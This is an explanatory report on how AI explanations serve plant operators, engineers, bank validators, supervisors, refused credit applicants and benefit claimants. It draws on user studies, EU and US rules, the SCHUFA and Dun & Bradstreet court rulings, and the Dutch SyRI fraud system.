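Operators at a German power plant rated feature importance as the most helpful part of another EXPLAIN dashboard, according to *Human-Centered Explainable AI for Process Industries*, a guidebook published at the end of the EXPLAIN project. Their view differed from that of operators at the copper operation and the pulp mill, probably because the tasks differed. The power-plant model looked for anomalies, and its importance scores indicated where in the plant an anomaly was coming from, so the control room could send a field operator to the right place. At the copper operation and the pulp mill, operators wanted to know how to influence a forecast, and a sensor's importance did not show which setting to change.

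The pump's Shapley values might therefore be more useful on a larger site. If one model watched 200 pumps and raised a single alarm for the whole site, an attribution that pointed to pump 17 would save a long search, even though it could not show whether the cause was a worn bearing or a closed valve.

Power-plant operators also liked a counterfactual display that showed a signal's actual course beside its normal one, a comparison they had to make by hand in their existing systems. They found past cases very helpful, especially with links to logbook entries recording what colleagues had done. They wanted to open the dashboard on demand rather than have it always on screen, and they wanted the AI to raise alerts but leave the decisions to them. The developers added plain-language explanations after the evaluation, so the operators' ratings do not cover them. The guidebook does not report the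 number of operators or their scores.

Past cases were less successful in a later flotation dashboard, which drew old trends on top of current data in a way that could confuse operators. Operators also varied in how well they understood a band showing the forecast's uncertainty. In circuit board inspection, users valued a heatmap marking the defect together with a picture of a correct component. The same type of explanation can thus succeed or fail depending on the task and the details of the display.

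### The guidebook's procedure

The guidebook recommends three phases, which a team repeats as the design improves:

1. Study the work. The team visits the plant, maps the stages of the process and the decisions at each one, and writes down what users need as questions, following the method of Liao, Gruen and Miller. It also asks which existing systems operators trust and where those systems go wrong.
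2. Build a prototype for one use. Rough sketches are enough while the team is still choosing between ideas. Realistic tests need a more complete version.
3. Test it with the people who will use it. The team gives them realistic tasks, times them, watches where they hesitate and interviews them afterwards. Surveys can help if there are enough participants.

For the pump, a team could replay ten recorded alarms, three of them false, and ask operators to choose an action for each. Half the operators would see the Shapley values and half would see the flow rate and the maintenance log. The team could then compare how quickly and how well each group chose.

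The guidebook also advises teams to judge the model's accuracy separately from the quality of its explanations. Operators often don't separate the two, so they may blame a good explanation for a poor forecast. The guidebook recommends considering explainability only once the model performs well, although its first phase is devoted to explanation needs. Teams can do both by asking about those needs early and building the dashboard later. Early questions might reveal that the pump model needs the flow rate as an input, while a dashboard built early would be wasted if the model never became accurate enough. The guidebook adds that simple rules, conventional statistics or human expertise may be sufficient without AI.

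EXPLAIN also let users correct the models, for example by marking false alarms. The guidebook warns that experienced and inexperienced operators may label the same situation differently, and suggests having experts review the labels or giving more weight to those from experienced operators. Operators may also mark a genuine alarm as false because they stopped the pump before it broke.

Plants may not have time for all this. The project struggled to recruit experienced operators, some of whom were too busy during normal operations to join trials. Retraining a complex model could take hours or days, so an operator who reported a mistake might not see any effect that shift.

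### Four interviews at Infineon

Engineers in the same factory can also want different things from explanations. For *Explainability Requirements for Industry 5.0*, Mević and Krivić (2026) interviewed four engineers at the chipmaker Infineon, where Mević works, about virtual metrology. This technique uses machine data to predict properties such as the thickness of a film on a wafer, so that the factory can make fewer physical measurements.

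Two of the four were unit process engineers, who keep daily production running. The other two were unit process development engineers, who create and improve the recipes that machines follow. Mević and Krivić describe their needs as follows:

| | Process engineers | Development engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Main question | What is wrong now, and where should I look? | How does the system reason, and can I trust it in unusual cases? |
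| Information wanted | Inputs and their limits; recent maintenance, recipe changes or new products | Basics of the algorithm; confidence; amount of supporting data; effect of changing a setting |
| Basis for trust | Scheduled checks, safety limits and alerts when the system needs checking again | A long record of correct predictions under varied conditions |

Some requests had little to do with explanation. Participants wanted the company to validate the system and keep checking it. One participant would first run the AI alongside the existing procedure and compare the results, as sceptics of explanation recommend. Participants also thought that people, not the system, should answer for mistakes, and that management should decide who was responsible before anyone relied on the predictions.

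Four interviews can establish very little. Each lasted about 15 minutes and had 15 set questions, seven of them about the participant's background, which left roughly eight minutes for AI. None of the four participants used AI in routine production work, so they mostly described what they would want from a system they did not have. Mević and Krivić emphasize that nobody asked for attribution scores, but the questions did not mention SHAP or any other method, and an engineer who has never seen a SHAP chart is unlikely to ask for one.

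The comparison between roles is weaker still, because the study had only two people in each. If half of all engineers wanted confidence scores, whatever their role, then in about one in eight studies of this size, both engineers in one role would ask for them and neither in the other would. The study assigns six needs to one role or the other. If half of engineers had each need, independently of the others, the chance of at least one such split would be about 55%. Even when all four participants shared a need, slightly less than half of engineers in general might have it, at the 95% confidence level, and that calculation assumes a random sample, which this was not.

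Mević and Krivić call their findings exploratory, but the interviews are still a useful source of questions. For example, plant staff would probably not think to ask whether their model can detect that someone has just serviced the machine, though the answer matters for almost any maintenance alarm.

### Long signals and short deadlines

Most factory data consists of time series, meaning readings taken one after another, which create difficulties that a table of loan applications does not. If each of the pump's two sensors takes a reading every five seconds, they produce 34,560 readings a day. If a model used every reading as a separate input, an attribution might give the temperature at 03:14:05 a share of 0.002 points, which nobody could use.

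SHAP can also feed the model unrealistic data. It measures the contribution of one reading by replacing it with a value from elsewhere in the data. The temperature might then go from 95 °C to 60 °C and back within ten seconds, which is impossible in a real pump. The model was never trained on such a signal, so its output may be meaningless. Kotriwala and colleagues considered it unclear how much this affects the reliability of the attributions. They also cite an evaluation in which LIME performed poorly on time series, probably because there were so many inputs and LIME fits only a simple linear formula.

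Grouping the readings into one block per sensor per hour gives the pump model 48 inputs, and an operator can check an explanation such as "temperature between 2 and 3 a.m. added 12 points" against the logbook. But replacing a whole hour of readings still creates an artificial jump at each end, and the cause may lie in an earlier block than the symptom. In the pulp digester, a change can take several hours to have any visible effect, so an operator who waits for the reading to change may correct the process twice.

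The time available also limits the choice of explanation method. An explanation takes time to compute and then time to understand, and in 2021 Kotriwala and colleagues knew of only one publication that had measured how long understanding takes. Suppose an estimate of the Shapley values needs 2,000 runs of the model at 50 milliseconds each. That takes 100 seconds, which is short enough for a planner but uses a third of the time if an operator has five minutes to decide. On a computer ten times slower, it takes almost 17 minutes, so the operator has to decide without the explanation.

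Computers near factory equipment are often slow, and the EXPLAIN guidebook reports that companies are reluctant to move their systems to the cloud because of security, regulation and cost. It suggests running explanations as a separate service so that they do not hold up the model. A plant could also compute them only when an alarm sounds instead of at every reading. *Next-Gen Explainable AI (XAI) for Federated and Distributed Internet of Things Systems* (Karras, Giannaros et al., 2026) reviews research on networks of connected devices in cities and on farms. It finds that researchers frequently apply computationally demanding explanation methods to small devices without accounting for delay, memory or energy use, and it proposes measuring all three along with accuracy.

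In *Why Industry 5.0 Needs XAI 2.0?*, Bobek, Nowaczyk and colleagues (2023) object to SHAP in maintenance partly because its computation time grows exponentially with the number of inputs. This is true of exact calculation in general, but SHAP was fast in the semiconductor yield study because the model consisted of decision trees. Their criticism of LIME, that a tiny change in the readings can alter its attributions considerably, is harder to answer. An operator might see temperature blamed at 9:00 and vibration at 9:05 while the pump runs exactly as before.

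### Railways, cities and energy

Outside factories, researchers have written many papers but gathered little evidence from users. Bobek and colleagues, who worked on electric vehicles, metro trains, steel plants and wind farms, report that some rule-based methods could identify an abnormal sensor or module in real time, but not the root cause. In transport, an imprecise explanation can send a maintenance team to the wrong component and leave the faulty one in service. Wind-farm planners need to know how serious and how complicated a fault is. Bobek and colleagues propose assessing this by combining the model's output with inspection reports and expert knowledge.

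They also argue that explanations should give experts new knowledge that leads to action, not just confirm what they already know. That suits process engineers better than operators, who may find confirmation useful when deciding whether to believe an alarm. They make this argument in a short position paper based on the project's experience, and did not test it on users.

*Shedding Light on Explainable AI* (2026) reviews research on the maintenance of transport infrastructure such as railways, bridges and roads. Its main example is a warning that a rail fastener will fail within days. According to the review, this warning is of limited use unless the crew also learns whether vibration, temperature or past wear contributed. The review finds that studies rarely check whether explanations remain stable when data are noisy or incomplete, as they often are outdoors. If a storm disables one of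 a bridge's sensors, for instance, the explanation might give more weight to neighbouring sensors even though the bridge has not changed. The review's count of 163 studies is doubtful, because it reports assessing 301 full papers and excluding 174, which would leave 127.

*Human-in-the-Loop XAI for Predictive Maintenance* reviews 63 journal articles from 2019 to early 2025 on manufacturing, energy and transport. It recommends adding explanations to the rule-based maintenance systems that organisations already have, which would spare crews from learning a separate tool. The number of articles does not indicate how strong the evidence is, because not every article reports a trial with maintenance crews.

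Evidence from people who run electricity grids or buildings is especially scarce. The New York grid project that Rudin describes concerned readable models and their accuracy, not what repair crews wanted from an explanation. The closest evidence from users comes from the German power plant, and it may not apply to grids or buildings. A power-plant operator can send a colleague to look at a valve, whereas a fault on a grid can spread over a wide area in seconds. A building manager may have no control room and may first learn of a fault when a tenant complains of the cold. Developers would need to ask grid operators and building managers what they need before designing explanations for them.

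### What the law requires of machinery

The EU AI Act would not normally require explanations for a model that predicts film thickness or copper recovery, although papers on industrial AI often cite the Act as a reason to provide them. The EXPLAIN guidebook quotes Articles 13 and 14, which set duties for high-risk systems, but those duties would not apply because such a model is not normally a safety component. Mević and Krivić mention a legal right to explanation, but that right belongs to people affected by decisions, so it does not cover decisions about wafers.

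The 2026 amendment reduced the Act's role further. Previously, an AI safety component of a machine was high-risk under the Act if the machine needed a third-party safety assessment, and Articles 13 and 14 would have applied to it directly. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, explains that the amendment moved machinery from Section A of the Act's Annex I to Section B, so some of the Act's obligations no longer apply to it. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* describes the aim as removing overlaps, so that machinery has to comply only with its own sector's safety rules.

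Those rules do not yet contain equivalent requirements for AI. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* (2026), the European Commission must add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation, the EU's safety law for machines. These could restore some duty to make a system understandable, but the extent of that duty will be unclear until the Commission has written them. Until then, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, manufacturers may rely on technical standards developed for the AI Act, and the existing safety requirements for machines remain in force.

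The amendment narrows the definition of a safety component to exclude aids whose failure would endanger nobody. This change applies from 2 August 2028, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation narrowing the scope of the safety component*. The Act's duties for AI in products start on the same day, so the narrower definition will limit them from the start.

Ståhl and Romani (2026) object in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* that workers' safeguards are now uncertain, because the Commission has until August 2028 to act and standards cannot create protections that the law does not guarantee. They imagine a forklift whose AI braking system fails to recognise a person stepping out from behind boxes. The driver gets no explanation, and a safety representative has no record to help establish whether the sensors or the training data were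 at fault. They fear that any further narrowing of the definition could exclude such brakes.

The forklift example is a good argument for keeping records. A heatmap of the camera image might help an investigator, but only if the forklift had stored the image, the sensor readings and the software version. A braking failure endangers people, so the present definition should still cover it. The more immediate risk is the gap before the new machinery requirements take effect.

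The Act still lists some industrial systems as high-risk, including safety components of utilities and certain systems that assign tasks to workers or monitor their performance. The explanation rules could therefore be stricter for a pump monitor in a public waterworks than for one in a factory. Most of the factory models in these studies are not covered by such rules, so an engineer who wants to know why a film came out too thick cannot demand an explanation under the Act and will have to get the requirement written into the purchase contract.

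## Finance: explanations for validators, supervisors and customers

Lenders, unlike most factories, often have a legal duty to explain a model's output to someone outside the organisation. They must also satisfy their own validators and their supervisor, the public authority that oversees them. Validators and supervisors ask whether the model is sound, while a refused customer asks why the lender said no and what would change the decision.

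In the lending version of the pump example, high debt replaces high temperature and a missed payment replaces high vibration. A validator would check whether about 30% of borrowers with high debt and no missed payment default. For applicants with both, the validator could not check the 60% estimate this way, because the lender refuses them and never learns whether they would have repaid. A refused applicant has no use for such checks, but would be helped by knowing that the missed payment made the difference. The validator would learn very little about the model from that explanation.

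### Where model-risk rules imply an explanation

Model risk is the danger that a bank loses money or makes bad decisions because a model is wrong or somebody misuses it. Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025), in *Managing explanations*, reviewed six sets of guidelines on it from Canada, Japan, the United Arab Emirates, the UK and the US. They wrote the paper for the Financial Stability Institute (FSI), the part of the Bank for International Settlements that works with financial supervisors, though the views in it are their own. Only a couple of the guidelines mention explainability, but banks would struggle to follow most of them with a model nobody understood:

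| Stage | What the guidelines expect | The difficulty with an opaque model |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | Directors understand models well enough to challenge them | They can question the results but not the reasoning |
| Documentation | A record of the theory, assumptions, logic and limitations | A large neural network has no short statement of its logic |
| Validation | Independent staff judge whether the design is conceptually sound | They can test outputs but cannot follow how the model combines its inputs |
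| Use | Business staff question the assumptions when an output makes no sense | They cannot tell which assumption produced it |
| Monitoring | Staff check whether changed conditions have affected the model | They may see that accuracy has fallen but not why |

Under the guidelines, banks should also rate each model's risk and check the riskier ones more thoroughly. An opaque model used for important decisions gets a high rating, so the models that are hardest to explain need the most explanation, which Pérez-Cruz and colleagues call "somewhat ironic". It is reasonable to check a mortgage model more closely if nobody understands it, but some of the checks can't be done without understanding the model.

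Models bought from other companies are harder still, because the seller may refuse to reveal how they work. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, which Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite, half the firms said they only partly understood the AI they used, because of third-party models. Japan's guidelines let a bank validate such a model with the best information it can get. In the United Arab Emirates, a bank must treat a third-party model it does not fully understand as unfit for purpose.

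Some rules also require a model's results to make sense to experts. Banks that use their own models to calculate how much capital they must hold to absorb losses need estimates that are "plausible and intuitive". Dutch regulators have pointed out that an AI model's estimate can be unintuitive but still prove better than a traditional model's. An expert who rejects every surprising pattern will exclude real ones as well as coincidences in the data.

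### Limits of the available methods

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues list five limits of explanation methods. An explanation may misrepresent what the model did, change sharply after a small change in the input, fail to apply to a wider population, or be plausible but misleading. There is also no accepted measure of whether an explanation is correct or complete.

The lack of such a measure matters more in lending than in a factory, because a lender's interests may conflict with those of a customer it refuses, whereas a plant gains nothing by misleading its own engineers. A lender with several defensible explanations for a refusal could give the one least likely to lead to a complaint. Supervisors could make this harder by requiring lenders to choose one explanation method before any applications arrive and to use it for every applicant.

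Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite research suggesting that a person can follow only about seven rules at once, so an examiner may not understand even a well-documented model. They recommend using several explanation methods and matching them to the audience. For example, a lender could tell a customer that it would have approved the mortgage if their average debt had been 15% lower.

### Accepting less explanation in return for safeguards

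Pérez-Cruz and colleagues would let banks use some models that fall short of the usual standard of explanation. According to *Explainability of an AI system*, a commentary on their paper from CDBF, a Swiss centre for banking and financial law, they want to avoid a situation where supervisors apply the existing guidelines so strictly that they effectively ban the most advanced models. Such a ban would deprive banks of potentially better tools for managing risk.

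A bank's developers would first have to justify choosing a complex model over a simpler one, for example by comparing the two in a variety of scenarios. If the complex model still fell short of the standard, the supervisor could allow it on two conditions. Its performance would have to be "unambiguously and significantly better", and the shortfall in explanation would have to be limited, taking into account how risky its use was. The bank would also need safeguards, which could include:

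- frequent tests, some by outsiders, of whether the model gives stable and repeatable results
- continuous monitoring of its outputs
- stronger controls on data and more human oversight
- a circuit breaker that stops the model automatically in extreme or unexpected conditions

For uses that could seriously harm the bank or its customers, the bank would also have to be ready to withdraw the model quickly.

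It could be hard to show that a model is unambiguously better. Suppose a scorecard and a neural network each select 20,000 past applicants, and 5% of those the scorecard selected defaulted, compared with 4% of those the network selected. The network would have avoided 200 defaults, a difference too large to be explained by chance. But if all the loans came from years of low unemployment, the comparison would not show which model would do better in a recession. The safeguards also work more slowly for loans than for pumps. Borrowers may take a year or more to default, so a circuit breaker would have to react to earlier signs, such as unusual applications or a sudden change in the refusal rate.

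The paper does not define a limited shortfall, and CDBF is also cautious about that condition. A supervisor's permission also would not cancel the bank's legal duties to customers. A bank might persuade its supervisor that a neural network was safe and still be unable to give a refused applicant accurate reasons for the decision.

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues would be stricter with models that calculate capital. They suggest allowing complex AI models only for certain risks and loans, or setting a higher output floor, which limits how far a bank's own model can reduce its capital requirement. Under Basel III, the current international standard, the floor is 72.5% of the figure from the regulators' standard method. In a simplified example, a bank has one loan portfolio and must hold capital equal to 8% of its risk-weighted value:

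| Method | Risk-weighted value | Capital required |
|---|---|---|
| Regulators' standard method | €100 million | €8 million |
| AI model, no floor | €60 million | €4.8 million |
| AI model, 72.5% floor | €72.5 million | €5.8 million |
| AI model, illustrative 85% floor | €85 million | €6.8 million |

The higher floor would reduce the damage from a serious mistake in an opaque model without anyone having to explain the model. The bank would still benefit from a model that measured risk more accurately.

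### US guidance since April 2026

The American guidelines in the FSI review no longer apply. On 17 April 2026, the three main federal bank regulators issued new guidance, known as SR 26-2. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced SR 11-7, the main US guidance since 2011, and SR 21-8, a 2021 statement on models used to detect money laundering. In a companion bulletin, *Model Risk Management* (2026), the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, also withdrew its handbook on model risk and its 1997 guidance on credit scoring.

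According to Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, if a model's conceptual soundness was hard to evaluate, the handbook called for an assessment of whether the model was explainable enough for its use. Examiners were also supposed to check whether banks considered explainability when rating their models' risk.

SR 26-2 treats interpretability measures as one option among several. Validators still judge conceptual soundness, but the agencies accept that examining a model's theory may be less practical for some models than using interpretability measures or benchmarking the model against others. A validator could summarize a boosted-tree model's SHAP values across thousands of applications, or run a scorecard on the same applications and investigate the cases where its results differ from the model's. The guidance also recommends comparing predictions with actual outcomes and monitoring the model as conditions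 change, as sceptics of explanation would.

The agencies say they will not criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance, but they can still act if poorly managed model risk leads a bank to break the law or operate unsafely. They expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

The guidance excludes generative AI, such as a language model that drafts text, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence, but it covers other AI models. If a bank used boosted trees to estimate default and a language model to summarize applicants' documents, SR 26-2 would cover only the boosted trees, even if a misleading summary affected the decision. The bank would have to choose its own controls for the language model. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* criticises the agencies for leaving banks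 to work this out. In April, the agencies planned to ask for comments on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI.

On 4 November 2026, the OCC published a framework to help its examiners assess banks' use of AI, including agents. The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) announced it using the US government's current term for AI in general. The framework itself (OCC, 2026) covers credit decisions, payments, fraud detection and customer service. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, explainability is one of several factors a bank may consider when it rates a system's risk. Others are the consequences of a decision, how easily the bank can reverse it, and how independently the system acts.

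The framework sets no new requirements for banks, but it may still influence them. *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners* (Schroeder, 2026) reports that banks typically comply closely with such guidance. In *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (NJTODAY.NEWS, 2026), the campaign group Better Markets says the framework neglects the risk of unfair lending when algorithms refuse credit without clear reasons. The framework does state that AI leaves banks' legal obligations unchanged and that AI's opacity can make an outcome harder to explain. Customers would be better protected if examiners also had to compare a sample of refusal letters with what the model calculated.

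British guidance gives explainability a more definite role. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises UK banks, issued its principles in May 2023. They list a lack of explainability among the factors that make a model complex, and complexity counts towards the model's risk rating. A UK bank that replaced a scorecard with a neural network might therefore have to validate it more often and more thoroughly. The PRA also expects banks to understand a model's merits and limitations and communicate them to its users. SR 26-2 also treats complexity as a source of risk but does not single out explainability in this way. The 2023 draft of Canada's E-23 guideline would have had validators ensure that the relevant people could understand a model. The Canadian regulator published the final version in September 2025, and it takes effect in May 2027.

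### Reasons for refused credit in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, have required US lenders to give refused applicants reasons since long before machine learning was common. Once an application is complete, the lender has 30 days to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses credit, it must give specific reasons or tell the applicant how to get them.

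Under *Comment for 1002.9*, the official commentary on these notices from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the lender must disclose the principal reasons, and these must accurately describe factors it actually used. If the age of a car was a principal reason for refusing a loan, the lender must disclose it, even if the applicant cannot see why it matters. The CFPB sets no fixed number of reasons but considers more than four unlikely to help.

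If a lender uses both a score and a loan officer's judgement, its reasons for refusing a loan must come from the stage the applicant failed. For instance, if the applicant passed the scoring stage but an officer refused the loan because of unstable employment, the lender cannot give a low-scoring factor as the reason. If both stages contributed to a borderline refusal, the reasons must come from both.

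Even an accurate reason may be of little use to the applicant. The lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against them, so it can write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". Someone who has lived in the same flat for 15 years might not understand that reason.

### How the comparison changes the main reason

The commentary describes two acceptable ways to choose reasons from a credit score, and they can give different answers. In both, the lender calculates how far the applicant fell below an average on each factor:

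shortfall on factor j = average score on j − applicant's score on j

One method uses the average for applicants whose total was at or slightly above the pass mark, and the other uses the average for all applicants.

Suppose a lender scores applicants on their credit history and their credit use, meaning how much of their available credit they have already borrowed. More points are better. One applicant gets 10 points for history and 20 for credit use.

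| | Credit use | Credit history | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant's score | 20 | 10 | |
| Average of just-passing applicants | 35 | 30 | |
| Shortfall against just-passing applicants | 15 | 20 | Credit history |
| Average of all applicants | 45 | 25 | |
| Shortfall against all applicants | 25 | 15 | Credit use |

The lender may use either method, and the score and decision are the same under both. With two factors, the lender would probably list both, so the choice of method would change only their order. But if there were ten factors and room for four reasons, the choice could remove a factor from the letter.

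These shortfalls are also Shapley values with the sign reversed and the average as the baseline. A scorecard adds up its points, so each factor contributes the same amount whatever order the factors are added in. The disagreement comes from the choice of baseline, as it did with the pump, so computing the Shapley values exactly would not resolve it.

The comparison with just-passing applicants is more useful to someone who wants to reapply, because it shows what separated them from people who got a loan. But neither main reason shows how much would have to change. Suppose the pass mark and the just-passing applicants' average total are both 65, and the refused applicant has 30 points. Raising history to the just-passing average of 30 would bring the total to 50, and raising credit use to 35 instead would bring it to 45. The applicant would have to do both to reach 65, so someone who spent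 two years improving only the factor named first could be refused again.

The method also needs adapting when factors interact, because each factor then has no fixed score of its own. In the lending version of the pump example, debt is the main reason if the baseline is someone with neither high debt nor a missed payment. But applicants who just pass have high debt and no missed payment, so compared with them, the missed payment accounts for the whole difference. The commentary allows other methods if their results are substantially similar to those of either standard method, so a lender that uses SHAP should be able to justify its baseline.

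### The present status of the US rules

The CFPB has withdrawn its advice on how these duties apply to AI. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the CFPB concluded that lenders had to give specific reasons for a refusal even if their algorithms were too complex for them to identify those reasons. Circular 2023-03 dealt with the regulation's sample forms. Its text, reproduced by Justia (2024), describes a checklist of common reasons with space to add others. The CFPB warned lenders not to pick the closest item if it was not the actual reason.

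The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars as withdrawn on 12 May 2025. Lenders must still give accurate and specific reasons, because the Act and Regulation B require them. But the withdrawal removed the bureau's statement that using a complex algorithm does not excuse a lender from this duty, so a lender might now find it easier to try arguing that it does.

In October 2026, two organisations sued over the CFPB's decision to remove or narrow three protections in Regulation B (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). The duty to give reasons is not one of the three, and the case does not challenge it.

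From 1 January 2027, Colorado will require banks to disclose clearly that they use AI in decisions affecting customers. Banks will also have to show refused customers all the data the AI used and give them a way to correct mistakes, according to Crosman (2026), in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*. This could help someone whose file contains another person's debt, a mistake they might not discover if the bank gave only "credit history" as the reason. It would help less if every record were correct, because a list of data does not show which items affected the decision.

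### Two European rulings on credit scores

In the EU, customers who are refused can rely on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 22 restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. Organisations may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. For these decisions, Article 15 also entitles the person to meaningful information about the logic involved.

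Credit scoring often involves two companies, and it was unclear which one owed the customer an explanation. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that estimate how likely people are to pay, and sells them to lenders. After a lender refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA about her data. The agency gave her the score and a general description of its method but kept the weights secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that the lenders made the decisions.

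In its SCHUFA ruling of December 2023 (case C-634/21), the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the score to decide whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. Without this rule, there would be a gap in protection, because the credit agency would owe no explanation and the lender might not know how the score worked. When the ruling applies, the agency needs one of the three legal grounds and must respect the customer's right to information. If it relies on a contract or on consent, the customer can also ask for human intervention and contest the decision.

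The ruling does not make every credit score an automated decision. If a loan officer seriously weighed the score against other evidence, the lender might not have drawn strongly on it. If the officer simply followed the score, the lender would still have drawn strongly on it. A lender that relies on human review should therefore record how often its officers depart from the score, and why.

The second case concerned what an explanation must contain. A mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The credit agency resisted disclosing the logic behind the assessment, arguing partly that it was a trade secret.

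In February 2025 (case C-203/22), the Court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. The explanation had to be concise, easy to understand and easy to obtain. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The Court suggested that it might be sufficient to tell the customer how far different personal data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation.

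An agency could tell the applicant with 30 points that it had assessed credit use and credit history, what it had recorded for each, and that improving only one of them to the just-passing average would not have been enough. This explanation would be easier to use than the scoring formula and more informative than just "credit history". It would not show whether the scoring method was fair to other people, which a regulator would have to investigate across many cases.

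An agency that withholds information from a customer as a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the agency's interests against the customer's and decides how much the customer can see. The authority or court may let the agency keep its formula secret.

The two rulings apply only if the decision counts as automated. When a loan officer makes a real decision with help from an AI score, the customer might instead rely on Article 86 of the AI Act, though that right may have little effect before December 2027.

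### What bank staff and customers find useful

Kuiper, van den Berg and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Explainable AI in the Financial Sector*, interviewed staff at three banks and two supervisory authorities in the Netherlands about consumer credit, credit risk and money laundering detection. The banks and supervisors differed over how much an explanation should cover. The researchers recommend explaining the model separately from the wider system, which includes the people and procedures around it. A bank could have a good SHAP chart for its credit model and still be unable to explain when a loan officer may overrule the model. The study covered only five organisations in one country, so it cannot show how common this disagreement is.

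In *"There Is Not Enough Information"* (2022), Schoeffer, Kuehl and Machowski showed about 400 members of the public an automated loan decision with varying amounts of explanation. The amount of information affected whether people felt adequately informed, and those who did tended to find the system more trustworthy. In their comments, participants asked for explanations that were consistent, showed whether a higher value for a factor helped or hurt, and suggested what an applicant could do. A US notice that gives only "length of residence" as a reason meets neither of the last two requests.

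In *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2023), Yurrita, Draws and colleagues also used loan applications to test how 267 people responded to explanations, human oversight and the chance to contest a decision. Explanations made people feel better informed, and the chance to contest the decision improved their views of the procedure. The researchers found no evidence that human oversight affected either. Some participants wanted more information, while others risked being overloaded by it.

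Participants in both studies judged invented cases, so they had no loan at stake and no records of their own to correct. The studies also measured what people thought of the decision process, and a persuasive but inaccurate explanation might have received similar ratings. A lender could get better evidence by randomly sending refused applicants either a letter with the standard reasons or one that also states what would have changed the result. It could then count how many in each group corrected a mistake or qualified when they applied again.

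## Public administration: reasons owed to the people decided about

Someone whose benefit is stopped cannot apply to another government, the way a refused borrower can apply to another lender. Public bodies also act under powers limited by law, so they must be able to show that a decision falls within those powers. Many legal systems therefore require them to give reasons. The Dutch General Administrative Law Act requires a decision to rest on proper reasons. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that a state must tell welfare recipients why it intends to stop their payments and let them respond before it does so. English common law imposes no general duty to give reasons, although many statutes do.

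Giving people reasons helps them challenge wrong decisions, whether or not explanations make the original decisions more accurate. If a benefits office decides 10,000 claims and gets 98% of them right, 200 people receive wrong decisions, and they cannot tell from the error rate that theirs are wrong. Someone who learns that the office thinks she lives with a partner can send evidence that she lives alone. If she appeals, the court needs the same information to check whether the office applied the right rule to facts it could support.

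Better testing might help more people than clearer letters, as sceptics of explanation could argue. If testing halved the 200 wrong decisions, it would spare 100 people, while clearer letters might lead only 50 of the 200 to a successful appeal. That would be a good reason to pay for testing first, but the remaining 100 people would still need a way to get their decisions changed.

### One claim and two kinds of reason

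Krishnan's distinction between the cause of an output and its justification matters in practice in a benefits office. In an invented example, a woman receives the rate for people who live alone, and a risk model searches for claimants who may be living with a partner. The model gives her claim 30 points because her home uses very little water and 25 because she shares a bank account with a man registered elsewhere. Claims with 50 points or more go to an investigator. A real Dutch project launched in 2005 used water consumption to check the living situation of benefit recipients in 65 municipalities, according to The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020).

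If the office then stops her benefit, she could ask for two different things:

| | Explanation of the score | Justification of the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Why did the model select my claim? | Why am I not entitled to the money? |
| Answer | Water use added 30 points and the bank account 25, and the threshold is 50 | The single rate is for people who live alone, and the evidence shows that you have lived with a partner since March |
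| Possible mistake | The water reading came from another flat | The man only visits at weekends |

A perfectly faithful explanation of the score would not justify stopping the benefit, because entitlement does not depend on water use, and a two-month hospital stay might explain hers. If an investigator visited and found good evidence that her partner lived there, the office could justify its decision without mentioning the model. She would still have reason to ask why the office had investigated her. If the model gave points for foreign nationality, selecting her for investigation could be discriminatory even if the investigator's finding was correct.

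The two answers are nearly the same when software only applies a legal rule, such as comparing a claimant's income with a limit. They differ when a model relies on statistical indicators instead of the facts that decide entitlement.

According to a letter from the Dutch government (2026), public agencies in the Netherlands say that automated risk selection helps them choose which applications or files need an employee's attention. The government also reports that the first findings of a study of these agencies gave no sign of fully automated decisions based on profiling. An employee who takes over a selected file still has to find legal reasons for the decision, and a risk score of 55 is not a legal reason. Where Article 86 of the AI Act applies, it covers both the reasons for selecting the file and the legal reasons for the decision.

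### What the Dutch government kept secret about SyRI

SyRI, short for Systeem Risico Indicatie, was a Dutch system for detecting possible fraud in benefits, allowances and taxes. It let public bodies combine up to 17 categories of data, including people's work, housing and tax records. A risk model gave points for each warning sign, with more for rarer ones, and a total above a threshold counted as a potential hit. After analysts checked for false positives, the ministry could issue a risk report, which marked someone as worth investigating and could stay on file for two years.

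The government told The Hague District Court that the model was a simple decision tree. If so, it was probably interpretable, but nobody outside the government could read it. The government kept the warning signs secret because people might change their behaviour to avoid them, and gave the court no way to check its description. It also had no legal duty to tell people that it had processed their data or issued a risk report about them. They could ask to see the register of reports, but would first have had to suspect they were on it.

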